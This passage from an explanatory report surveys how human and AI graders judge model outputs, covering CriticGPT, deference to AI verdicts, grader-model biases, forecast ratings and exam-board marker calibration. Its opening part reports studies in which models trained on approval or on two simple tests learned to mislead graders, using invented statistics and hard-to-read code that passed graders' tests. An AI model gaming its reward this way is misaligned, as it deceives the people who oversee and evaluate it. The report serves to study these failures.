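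In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers had the passage and three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

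One version of the reading model learned from ratings of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because students in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong verdicts, before | Wrong verdicts, after | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
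|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Graders approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers after training, although the models' accuracy hardly changed. In the first row, the graders' true negative rate (q0) fell from 59% to 35%, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

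Carelessness doesn't explain the errors, because the freelancers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Most graders got worse, between 71% and 90% depending on the task and reward, so a few gullible graders don't explain the errors either.

Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers sometimes contradicted themselves. Afterwards they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more believable. One grader accepted a wrong answer because of its made-up statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so the students had to rely on their tests. In one example, its program passed every test the grader wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones.

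Only some of these errors come from deference. A grader who believes a statistic because it sounds authoritative is deferring to the author, but a student whose tests all pass has checked the program, though not well enough. Telling graders to be more sceptical might help with deference, but the student needs better tests.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled graders far less often, so the problem came mainly from the original reward. The figures show that approval can rise while the quality of the work stays the same. They don't show how often a 2026 model would mislead an expert with more time, because the study used small models from 2023 and gave graders only minutes.

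### A critic that points out errors

One response is to give graders a model that looks for errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and recorded an explanation of each bug. The researchers then trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques of such programs. For comparison, other contractors with a median of five years' Python experience also reviewed programs, and they spent about 50 minutes on each review.

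CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, but it also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone. They reported fewer nonexistent bugs than it did, but still more than people working without it. On a separate set of programs with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the edited critiques to those by unaided people 60.4% of the time.

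The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments, so they weren't simply accepting its advice. They added their own comments less often. A reviewer who is busy checking a model's list may therefore overlook a flaw that isn't on it. Researchers could measure this risk by comparing how often people with and without CriticGPT's help catch the bugs it missed.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer decided the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second person rated "flawless" answers that low 6% of the time.

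The difference between 24% and 6% probably overstates how much the critiques improved people's judgment. CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group, so more of them may have been bad. Some reviewers may also have accepted a problem that CriticGPT had invented. Asking people who hadn't seen the critiques to rate the same answers would help separate these explanations.

Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working program from a pair written for a hard competition problem, without running either. Critiques made no significant difference to how well they did. The researchers had needed many attempts to get a correct program from ChatGPT, but they gave an early version of the critic only one attempt at each critique. More attempts might have made the critiques more helpful.

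### Showing a verdict or showing evidence

Unlike a critique, which points out particular flaws, a verdict gives the grader a conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared the effects of showing raters different parts of an AI assistant's output. The raters judged whether individual sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, and trained fact-checkers supplied the reference labels. The assistant, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict.

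The comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant often gave different verdicts when run repeatedly, and its majority verdict was right on only 60.5% of them. Each group of raters saw different information. The table shows how often each group was right. The 45% figure is calculated from the other published figures.

| What raters saw | All sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
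| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Also seeing the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised raters' agreement with it by about 15 points when it was right, and by slightly more when it was wrong. This counts every wrong rating as agreement with a wrong assistant. Raters evidently couldn't tell its good explanations from its bad ones. The quotations alone helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong, perhaps because they were often useful even when the assistant had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

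On sentences the assistant got wrong, showing its verdict alone didn't significantly lower accuracy. Showing the verdict with a confidence score lowered accuracy by an estimated 8 or 9 points, and showing it with its full explanation lowered accuracy by about 16. An explanation meant to help people check a verdict can therefore make a wrong verdict more persuasive.

The display warned raters that the assistant could be wrong, but they still followed its mistakes, including some raters who could double their hourly pay by being right at least 80% of the time. Another group saw two opposing outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. This prevented over-reliance but didn't improve accuracy, and the group was right 64.9% of the time.

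The effect also changed as raters gained experience. In a later round, unassisted raters were right on 74.1% of the same sentences, while those given all the assistance, including the confidence score, were right on 70.0%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference. A developer who tests assistance on beginners can't assume that it will help experts.

The experiment measured how much a true-or-false verdict influenced people on questions of fact. It doesn't show how much a grader would raise an essay's mark after seeing that a model had given it 9 out of 10. The influence could be stronger for essays, because a grader can look up a fact but not the quality of an argument.

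### When to use the machine's verdict

On most sentences, raters would have been more accurate if they had copied the assistant. Over all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for a single unaided rater. The best results came from using the assistant's verdict where it was confident and a majority vote of people for the other 280 sentences. This method was 89.3% accurate, and 91.3% accurate when those people saw the quotations.

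Some of that last gain may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In the later round, the same division of work reached 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw the quotations. Either way, people improved on the assistant by judging the cases where it was least reliable.

The table of results suggests when a verdict is worth showing. If the assistant is right on a share p of the sentences, and its effect on raters stays the same, their accuracy would be

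with quotations: 0.793p + 0.640(1 − p)

with everything: 0.86p + 0.45(1 − p)

Showing raters everything, including the assistant's verdict, is better than showing them only quotations when p is above about 74%. But above about 76%, the assistant is more accurate alone than with either group of raters, so showing people the verdict is the best choice only in the narrow range between. The exact thresholds depend on the sentences, because people would also do better on easier ones.

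Showing raters an AI assistant's verdict does more damage when their ratings serve as reference labels. On the 280 sentences, unaided raters agreed with the assistant about 58% of the time, close to its true accuracy of 60.5%. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdict agreed with it about 74% of the time. A developer who used this second group's ratings as labels would overestimate the assistant's accuracy by about 13 points.

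Raters may not notice that a machine's verdict has influenced them, so scores given without seeing one are a better test of its influence than asking the raters. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite research suggesting that people rely less on bad advice if they have to decide before they see it.

### Telling persuasion from conformity

Graders' scores usually move closer together after discussion. The graders may have persuaded one another with reasons, or some may have given in to the majority. The raters of philosophical critiques were told not to change a score merely because others disagreed, but they may not have followed that instruction.

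Suppose four people independently mark a proof out of 7. Researchers have planted a false step in it, and only the fourth grader notices. The first marks are 6, 7, 6 and 2. After discussing the proof, the graders may all settle on 2 because the fourth shows the others the flaw, or on 6 because the fourth gives in. They agree perfectly in both cases, but the discussion improves the marks only in the first.

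Researchers need the blind first marks to see which graders changed their marks, and written reasons to check whether the three who lowered theirs can identify the false step. A grader can invent a reason after deferring, so researchers should compare it with the explanation recorded when the error was planted. Such records also make grading more consistent. In the CriticGPT study, contractors agreed more often about whether a critique had caught the recorded bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints.

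Some groups in this test should mark a sound proof after one member has received a convincing but false objection to it. With only flawed proofs, a group that gives in to every objection would get them all right. If the other members accept the objector's view on 80% of flawed proofs and 70% of sound ones, they are mostly yielding to objections regardless of merit.

The same subtraction can be applied to the fact-checking experiment. The quotations raised agreement with the assistant by 8 points when it was right and lowered it by 2.5 when it was wrong, so they made raters more accurate. The full output raised agreement by about the same amount in both cases, as deference would. To separate the two influences on a panel, researchers could show some graders only the other members' scores and show the rest the members' reasons without names or scores.

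Planted errors may differ from the ones models make naturally. The bugs that OpenAI's contractors inserted were harder for people to catch, and more serious on average, than natural bugs that people had already found. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at finding errors from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but little better than guessing on the errors that arose in Wen and colleagues' own experiment. A good test set therefore includes errors that models made naturally.

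### What sways a grader model

Researchers can test grader models for deference by changing a detail that shouldn't matter and checking whether the verdict changes. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) built such tests for twelve biases, including favouring an answer because it has a citation, because most people supposedly prefer it, or because a famous model supposedly wrote it.

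In October 2026, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran nine of these tests on newer graders. They compared seven language models with Jev, the classifier that writes no explanation, and seven others of its kind, known as "typed decision models". The graders chose the better of two answers. Since a grader may also change its verdict when it sees the same answers again, the researchers subtracted those changes:

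excess = share of verdicts changed by the cue − share changed by simple repetition

The table gives the excess per 100 verdicts, as a range where it covers several models.

| Cue | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five language models of 2026 | Eight decision models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Most people prefer" the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1–6 | 3–27 |
| Famous model named as author of the worse answer | 10 | 6 | 1–6 | 2–21 |
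| Invented citation in the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9–32 | 8–18 |
| Invented citation in the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26–35 | 8–38 |
| Emotional tone in either answer | 17 | 30 | 29–38 | 24–39 |

The 2026 language models, which include GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly deferred to a claimed majority or a famous name. But every grader had instructions to ignore the assistants' names, so the models might defer more to famous names without those instructions.

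GPT-3.5 Turbo chose an answer more often when it had an invented citation, but every other grader chose it less often, so the large numbers for citations mostly do not reflect deference. Avoiding answers with invented citations looks like good judgment when the citation is in the worse answer, but it lowers accuracy when the citation is in the better one. Some citations were absurd, such as a remark about a bird leaving its nest attributed to Nelson Mandela, so distrust may have been reasonable. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only a test with real citations could settle this.

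The 2026 language models also chose the better answer 55 to 77 percentage points less often when it sounded cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten the answers and may also have made them less clear, so tone may not account for the whole drop.

Some decision models were much more susceptible to a claimed majority. Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, while two decision models built on it changed 26 and 27. The additional training or the lack of a written explanation may have caused this, and the experiment can't separate the two.

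Most cues mainly changed verdicts that a decision model had been unsure about. They changed 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. These figures exclude tests with an emotional tone or a citation in the better answer, which also changed confident verdicts. A developer could send uncertain verdicts to a second grader, but that would miss the confident verdicts changed by these two cues.

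The tests also included planted errors, in which GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better solution so that its reasoning was nonsense but its final answer stayed correct. GPT-3.5 Turbo overlooked the nonsense in 35 of 100 cases beyond chance, and the 2026 language models in 2 to 10. These flaws were much more obvious than a missing condition in a proof, so the result is weak evidence of how well the models catch realistic errors.

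None of these tests used a calm, confident tone or an earlier grader's verdict, but there are signs that both could matter. The more lenient graders gave slightly higher scores to proofs dense with mathematical formatting, and the AI agents that wrote research papers gave too much weight to a favourable verdict from an outside reviewing tool. Grader models share many errors even when they can't see one another's verdicts, so agreement between them isn't evidence that they conform to one another.

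A direct test would have a model grade the same answers in three separate runs, one with no earlier score, one with an accurate score and one with a false score. If the model's grades move equally far towards the accurate and false scores, the model is deferring to them. If its grades move towards the accurate score but not the false one, the earlier score is helping it to grade.

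## Forecasts: whether well-rated reasoning predicts better

In most of the tests so far, graders were scored on their agreement with experts, who may be wrong. With forecasts, a grader rates a forecaster's explanation for a probability, and the forecast can later be checked against what happened. If forecasters with better-rated explanations are also more accurate, the ratings measure something besides the graders' taste. This is a test of validity, or whether a score measures what it is supposed to measure. Good ratings may not go with accuracy, since experts' standing among their peers was only weakly related to how accurate they were.

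The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of a forecast's probability, regardless of the argument for it. Someone who copies the odds from a betting market can forecast accurately without reasoning at all. Ratings of reasoning could therefore be correct and still fail to predict accuracy.

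### How many questions separate two forecasters

A single outcome is a poor test of a forecaster's reasoning, because good and bad reasoning can each lead to a right or wrong forecast. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, give the example of an event with a true probability of 60%, which Alice forecasts at 60% and Bob at 100%. Their expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.24 for Alice and 0.40 for Bob. But the event happens 60% of the time, and then Bob beats Alice with a score of 0 to her 0.16. Alice is ahead 83% of the time after ten such questions and 97% of the time after 25.

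Most forecasters differ by less than Alice and Bob. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability p, and another is always off by e. The expected gap between their Brier scores is e², and on a single question the gap has a standard deviation of 2e√(p(1 − p)). The gap equals its 95% margin of error when the number of questions is

n = 15.4 × p(1 − p)/e²

With p at 60%, that takes about 23 questions if the second forecaster is off by 40 points, 370 if the error is 10 points, and 1,500 if it is 5 points. Even with that many questions, the chance of a statistically significant result is only about half, and raising it to 80% takes twice as many. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, so ten questions about one election provide less evidence than ten unrelated questions.

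AI models' scores can be even closer together. On Prophet Arena, Yang and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 over 1,367 events, Grok 4 had 0.189 and Llama 4 Scout had 0.219. Based on the published margins of error, separating GPT-5 from Llama 4 Scout would take about 110 events, but separating it from Grok 4 would take about 3,300. Comparing the models event by event would take fewer, because a surprising outcome worsens both models' scores.

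### Explanations by human forecasters

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings with outcomes for 55,463 forecasts. The forecasts came from a 2011–2015 geopolitical tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. GPT-4o scored each explanation on 60 features, such as whether the forecaster used data on past events or oversimplified the situation. A regression then combined the 60 scores into one, giving weight to the features associated with accuracy.

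People had also rated the quality of some of the explanations during the tournament. The table shows how closely each kind of rating correlated with forecast accuracy for those explanations.

| Rating | Accuracy of a single forecast | Forecaster's accuracy over a season |
|---|---|---|
| People's ratings | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o's combined score | 0.23 | 0.50 |

Both kinds of rating predicted a forecaster's accuracy much better than the accuracy of one forecast, because averaging over many questions cancels out luck. Detecting a correlation of 0.07 between ratings and accuracy takes roughly 800 rated forecasts. A person's rating of the explanation is therefore very little help in deciding whether to trust a single forecast, but the average of many ratings helps a fair amount in choosing between forecasters.

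The comparison favours GPT-4o's score because the regression used outcomes to determine which features mattered, while the people had only their own idea of a good explanation. But the people also made an identifiable mistake by rewarding length. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of the word count, although length had almost no relation to the accuracy of a forecast. In the study by Marcoci and colleagues, longer explanations of logic and probability problems did tend to be more accurate, so whether length is a useful or misleading cue may depend on the task.

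GPT-4o's scores might have reflected training data about how events from 2011 to 2015 turned out. To rule this out, Karvetski and colleagues applied the same scoring to forecasts collected after the model's training cutoff. The correlations fell only slightly, from 0.19 to 0.16 for single forecasts and from 0.51 to 0.46 for forecasters. In this later set, people's ratings of how helpful an explanation was predicted the accuracy of single forecasts about as well as GPT-4o's scores did, but were much worse at predicting the accuracy of forecasters.

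GPT-4o's scores identified weak forecasters more reliably than the best ones, much as conference reviewers recognise poor papers better than excellent ones. A forecaster's accuracy in the previous season also predicted their accuracy better than their explanations did, so ratings of explanations are most useful for forecasters with no track record.

### Explanations by models

Prophet Arena takes its questions from Kalshi, an online market where people bet on events. About three-quarters of the questions concern sport. Every model receives the same news reports and market prices, then gives probabilities and a short explanation. In a separate analysis, Claude Sonnet 4 rated models' explanations from 1 to 5 on five criteria. People then rated 170 of the explanations on the same criteria, without knowing which model had written them or how Claude had scored them.

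On average, the people's scores differed from Claude's by 0.37 to 0.44 points, depending on the criterion, and more than 94% were within one point. Yang and colleagues call these differences strikingly low, but whether they are low depends on how widely the scores are spread. If people gave 60% of the explanations a 4, 20% a 3 and 20% a 5, a program that gave everything a 4 would be off by 0.40 on average and never by more than one point. If the scores were spread evenly from 1 to 5, the best fixed score would be off by 1.2 on average, and differences of about 0.4 would be good evidence of agreement.

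Yang and colleagues published each model's average score but not the spread of individual scores. The averages set a lower limit on that spread, because scores for individual explanations vary more than averages do. The last column of the table gives the smallest average distance from Claude's scores that a program could achieve by giving every explanation the same score. It is calculated from the averages of 11 models and assumes that the 170 explanations came from a similar mix of models.

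| Criterion | People's distance from Claude | Range of model averages | Fixed score's distance from Claude, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of sources | 0.43 | 2.97–3.71 | 0.22 |
| Use of evidence | 0.42 | 2.88–3.74 | 0.21 |
| Combining the evidence | 0.43 | 2.29–4.14 | 0.48 |
| Getting from reasoning to a probability | 0.37 | 2.14–3.97 | 0.46 |
| Recognising uncertainty | 0.44 | 2.87–3.95 | 0.29 |

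On two of the five criteria, combining the evidence and getting from reasoning to a probability, people's scores were closer to Claude's than any fixed score could have been. The agreement on those two reflects real differences between explanations, though the margin over a fixed score may be small. On the other three, the lower limit is too low to show whether the same is true. A correlation between the two sets of scores would have settled this for all five.

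Models with better-rated explanations did forecast better. The rank correlation between the 11 models' average ratings and their accuracy, calculated from the published tables, is 0.89. GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting came first on both, and Llama 4 Scout came last on both. Without the three lowest-rated models, the correlation falls to 0.73, just short of statistical significance for eight models. Three of those eight are settings of GPT-5, so there are fewer than eight independent data points.

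This correlation doesn't show that Claude could tell a model's good forecasts from its bad ones. A stronger model may write better explanations and also forecast better, without its forecasts depending on what it wrote. This is more likely because the models were given market prices. The market had a Brier score of 0.187, and of the 23 models only GPT-5 on its highest setting beat it, by 0.003. A model that repeated the market price would have been among the best forecasters, whatever explanation it wrote. Researchers could test Claude's ratings more directly by checking whether one model's highly rated forecasts were more accurate than its poorly rated ones.

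### Plausible science and actual discoveries

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, found a case in which plausible reasoning did not lead to accurate forecasts. Their test, CUSP, asks forecasting questions about 4,760 scientific advances from 2024 to 2026. For advances made after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 picked the method behind each one from a list of options 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, it was right only 49% of the time. Always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time.

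The models also had to propose their own method for each advance, and GPT-5.4-mini rated the proposals from 0 to 10. The six models' average scores were between 4.8 and 6.0 for feasibility but no higher than 3.3 for what the study calls "alignment". From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, the score for specific detail rose from 2.9 to 6.2, while alignment rose only from 2.2 to 3.3. Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models have become better at producing plausible ideas than at anticipating which ideas will succeed. Across the six models, the overall rating of the proposals had almost no relation to accuracy on the yes-or-no questions, but accuracy ranged only from 45% to 53%, so there was little variation to predict.

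The alignment scores are weaker evidence than they appear. Wu and colleagues interpret them as showing how well a proposal matched the method scientists actually used, but when describing the grading, they define alignment as whether the proposal addresses the stated problem. A proposal may also be sound without matching the successful method, since many problems have more than one solution.

The yes-or-no questions may also be flawed. GPT-5.4 was right about 50% of the time even on advances from before its training data ended, when it could have learned the answer. On 100 questions about AI research, people were right 73% of the time, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o with the same evidence, so at least those questions were answerable. However, the events had already happened, and some participants may have half-remembered them despite instructions to skip any they recognised.

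Wu and colleagues describe the agreement between their grader model and people as moderate. By a common convention, that means a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.5. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the grader and a person would agree on which of two proposals was better only 60% to 67% of the time. Such a grader can compare averages over thousands of proposals, but it isn't reliable enough to choose between two. Even with moderate agreement, the grader could score feasibility too high and alignment too low, which would exaggerate the gap on which the conclusion rests.

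### Experiments with a known answer

In a simulation, researchers know the right answer and can repeat the test. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) had ten models try to identify the mechanisms of simulated chemical reactions. For each of 200 reactions, a model had 20 candidate mechanisms and could run five experiments. After each experiment, software reported how well every mechanism fitted the data. A model succeeded if the true mechanism fitted best at the end. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 61% of the time and Qwen3-32B 39.5%.

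GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 rated the models' written reasoning from 0 to 2 on each of four steps. Nearly every model got top marks for keeping track of which mechanisms were still plausible, so that score didn't distinguish them. The models differed more in whether their proposed experiment tested the point at issue and whether they predicted what each mechanism would produce. In one example, a model proposed letting the starting material run short, because one mechanism would then stall and two others would continue. Another model identified the same mechanisms but proposed adding some of the final product, which didn't directly test the differences between those mechanisms.

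Two chemists independently rated 60 pieces of reasoning on these two steps. The table gives the rank correlations between the chemists' scores and the grader models' average, and between the grader models' scores and success across the ten models.

| Step | Between the two chemists | Each chemist with the grader models | Grader models' scores with success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the experiment | 0.727 | 0.407 and 0.535 | 0.92 |
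| Predicting the results | 0.651 | 0.590 and 0.723 | 0.74 |

On experiment design, the grader models agreed less with the chemists than the chemists did with each other, yet the grader models' scores were very strongly related to success. One reason is that each graded model's score averages ratings of 120 pieces of reasoning, which cancels much of the error in individual ratings. The table therefore can't show which step the grader models judged better. With only ten graded models, the 95% confidence intervals for the last column run from 0.62 to 1.00 and from 0.22 to 0.96. As on Prophet Arena, the relation is between models and could come from a general difference in ability.

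The grader models were given the reasoning but not told whether the experiment was informative, so a model could score highly by describing a poor experiment well. Kuroki and colleagues tested the effect of telling models what a good answer should contain by giving nine of the models instructions that spelled out all four steps. Every model's average score for predicting results went up, but success rates changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

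Yang and colleagues similarly found on Prophet Arena that asking models to structure their reasoning made no significant difference to their Brier scores. A rating that predicts performance across models can therefore rise without performance measurably improving. Developers who reward models for such ratings would need to keep checking the ratings against outcomes.

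## How examination boards calibrate markers, and what grader models need

Examination boards compare their markers with senior examiners because an essay's mark, unlike a forecast, can't be checked against later events. In England, four boards run the GCSE and A level exams that pupils take at about 16 and 18. According to Ofqual, the regulator, these exams produced more than 17 million scripts in summer 2025, and examiners marked them under about 73,000 contracts.

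### From sample scripts to adjudication

Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) describes how senior examiners choose some of the candidates' answers before live marking starts and give each a "definitive" mark. The principal examiner decides this mark, sometimes with a small group of colleagues. The marked samples show how to apply the mark scheme, such as how much credit to give a half-right explanation.

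Developers can prepare a grader model in a similar way. Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *LEXAM*, from 340 Swiss law exams. Two legally trained team members wrote grading instructions, tried them with GPT-4o on answers from a range of courses, and revised them until they were satisfied with the grading. The final test of the grader needs different answers, because instructions tuned on one set will work better on that set than on others.

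Markers must pass training and show that they understand the mark scheme, according to Schools Week's *Inside the exams factory*. They usually mark single questions instead of whole papers, which can reduce the halo effect.

A grader model also needs a qualifying test, and developers can run the cheaper parts of it before involving experts. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, did this for an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They set decision rules for each stage. They first checked for missing, off-scale or constant scores, then checked whether three candidate graders agreed with two commercial models about as well as those two agreed with each other. Two candidates did so on six of seven criteria. The researchers proposed an expert stage but did not carry it out. No expert graded any of the answers, so the candidates and the commercial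 models could all share the same errors.

During live marking, the board plants answers with definitive marks among each marker's work, without telling the marker which ones they are. These "seeds" typically make up about 5% of the answers. If a marker's marks differ too much from the definitive ones, the board stops them from marking until they have retrained. A marker who is too far out on one answer in four would, on average, first be caught on the fourth seed, after about 80 answers. When examiners mark on paper, they send samples to a senior examiner instead, and the board may give a poor marker's scripts to someone else, according to *How GCSE and A Level marking works*.

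Grader models need seeds even though they don't get tired, because both the model and the work it grades can change. Developers can use seeds to detect either change if the seeds include recent work and enough flawed answers. In the programming feedback study, only 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so 200 comments chosen at random as seeds would include about 15 invalid ones. Developers also have to keep seeds private, because a model may have learned the right verdict on a published seed during training.

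Some exams use double marking, in which two people mark the same work independently. Suppose two graders each reject 60% of flawed work and accept 90% of sound work, and an expert correctly settles every disagreement. If their errors are independent, both accept only 16% of flawed work, compared with 40% for one grader. The expert has to read 48% of the flawed work and 18% of the sound work. If the second grader is another run of the same model, the two will often miss the same flaws, and the expert won't see those cases because the graders agree.

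Even with these checks, consistency varies by subject. Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* reports that physics examiners gave a question its definitive mark 95% of the time and English examiners 50%. Part of the gap probably comes from the number of marks available, since two people are less likely to choose the same mark for a long essay than for a one-mark answer. An update to Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* found that consistency stayed fairly stable between 2013 and 2017.

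In *Exam marking consistency*, Sherwood complains that Ofqual has published the reliability of grades in 14 subjects only once, in 2018. He compares a 50% chance of getting the definitive grade to tossing a coin. The comparison is too harsh, because GCSEs have nine passing grades and a random grade would rarely be right. Tes reports that the chance of getting the definitive grade or one next to it was above 95% in every qualification Ofqual examined. All these figures measure agreement with senior examiners, who may themselves be wrong.

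### Separating severity from quality

When markers see different scripts, a high pass rate may mean that the marker is lenient or that the scripts are good. Boards can separate the two only if the markers' assignments overlap. The many-facet Rasch model is a statistical model that uses this overlap. In the ordinary Rasch model, the log-odds of success equal a person's ability minus the difficulty of the question. The many-facet version also subtracts the marker's severity:

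ln[P/(1 − P)] = θ − δ − α

Here P is the probability that the marker passes the answer, θ is the candidate's ability, δ is the question's difficulty and α is the marker's severity. For a scale with several marks, the equation applies to each step up the scale:

ln[P(mark k)/P(mark k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τ_k

The extra term τ_k is the difficulty of getting mark k instead of the mark below it.

Suppose Anna marks the scripts from School X and Ben marks those from School Y. Both also mark a shared batch:

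| Scripts | Anna's pass rate | Ben's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| School X | 80% | – |
| School Y | – | 60% |
| Shared batch | 75% | 50% |

School Y is slightly stronger than School X after adjusting for the markers' severity, even though School X has the higher raw pass rate. On the shared batch, Anna's log-odds of passing a script are ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 and Ben's are ln(0.50/0.50) = 0, so Ben is more severe by 1.10. Ben's log-odds for School Y are 0.41, so Anna's would be 0.41 + 1.10 = 1.51, a pass rate of about 82%. The example treats all the scripts in a batch as equally good, whereas a full analysis estimates each candidate's ability separately.

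The overlap shows only how severe markers are compared with one another. If Anna and Ben are both too lenient, the shared batch won't reveal it unless some of its scripts have definitive marks. The equation also treats markers as equally good at telling strong work from weak, so a marker who passes half of all scripts at random could appear to have ordinary severity.

A further assumption is that each marker is equally severe on every kind of work. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, collected data that test this for grader models. They had people and models write solutions to 15 German law cases, then chose 45 solutions: 15 by people working without AI, 15 by people working with AI, and 15 by models. Three reviewers, from a pool of five, graded each solution from 0 to 100 without knowing who had written it. Six models then graded the same solutions. The table shows how many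 points each model's scores were above or below the reviewers' on average. "Human-written" includes the solutions that people wrote with AI.

| Grader model | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −2.1 | +1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.6 | +6.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +2.1 | +5.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6.8 | +18.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +8.7 | +16.7 |

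Gemini was about 11 points more lenient towards model-written solutions than towards human-written ones, a difference of more than three standard errors. If a developer measured Gemini's leniency on human-written solutions and subtracted the resulting 6.8 points from every score, the scores for model-written solutions would still be about 11 points too high. The differences for the other graders could be due to chance.

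A grader's severity matters most when there is a fixed pass mark. Opus passed 58% of a larger set of solutions by 12 models, while Qwen passed 88%. The graders still ranked the 12 models in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 between GPT-5.4-mini and each of the other graders.

### How many markers to average

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k markers from the reliability R of one:

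reliability of the average = kR / [1 + (k − 1)R]

If one marker has a reliability of 0.50, four together have a reliability of (4 × 0.50)/(1 + 3 × 0.50) = 0.80, and it takes nine to reach 0.90. In the German-law study, one reviewer had a reliability of 0.63, for which the formula gives 0.84 with three reviewers.

The formula assumes that the markers' errors are independent. It can be badly wrong for grader models, because their correlated errors look like reliability. Suppose half the variance in scores comes from quality, a quarter from errors that all the graders share, and a quarter from each grader's own errors. Any two graders' scores then correlate at 0.75. A developer who treated 0.75 as the reliability of one grader would calculate a reliability of 0.92 for the average of four. But quality would account for only 62% of the variance in that average, and adding more graders could not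 raise that share above 67%.

### Repeating the same grading

Developers can measure a grader model's consistency more easily than a person's, because a model has no memory of its earlier marks unless someone supplies them. Nagl and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini grade the models' solutions three more times, and its scores for the same solution had a standard deviation of 3.45 points. If scores are normally distributed, that corresponds to a gap of about 6 points between the highest and lowest of three scores. The reviewers' highest and lowest scores for a solution differed by an average of 23.9 points.

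GPT-5.4-mini was therefore much more consistent with itself than the reviewers were with one another, but this didn't make its scores correct. On human-written solutions, the differences between its original scores and the reviewers' averages had a standard deviation of 13.4 points. Using the average of the three new runs instead didn't reduce this figure, which was 14.4. On model-written solutions, averaging reduced it from 16.2 to 14.6.

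Calibration results also vary by chance from run to run. GPT-5.4-mini's leniency on human-written solutions was almost exactly zero in the original run, but in the new runs its scores were 0.7, 0.9 and 3.5 points below the reviewers'. A developer who ran the calibration set only once might mistake a lucky result for perfect calibration.

### Choosing a scale

A grader's scores can also depend on the scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six benchmarks, on tasks such as judging summaries, chatbot answers and offensive language. The table gives the intraclass correlation between the average scores of the students and those of the models. The version used here counts it as disagreement if one group scores higher than the other by a constant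 amount.

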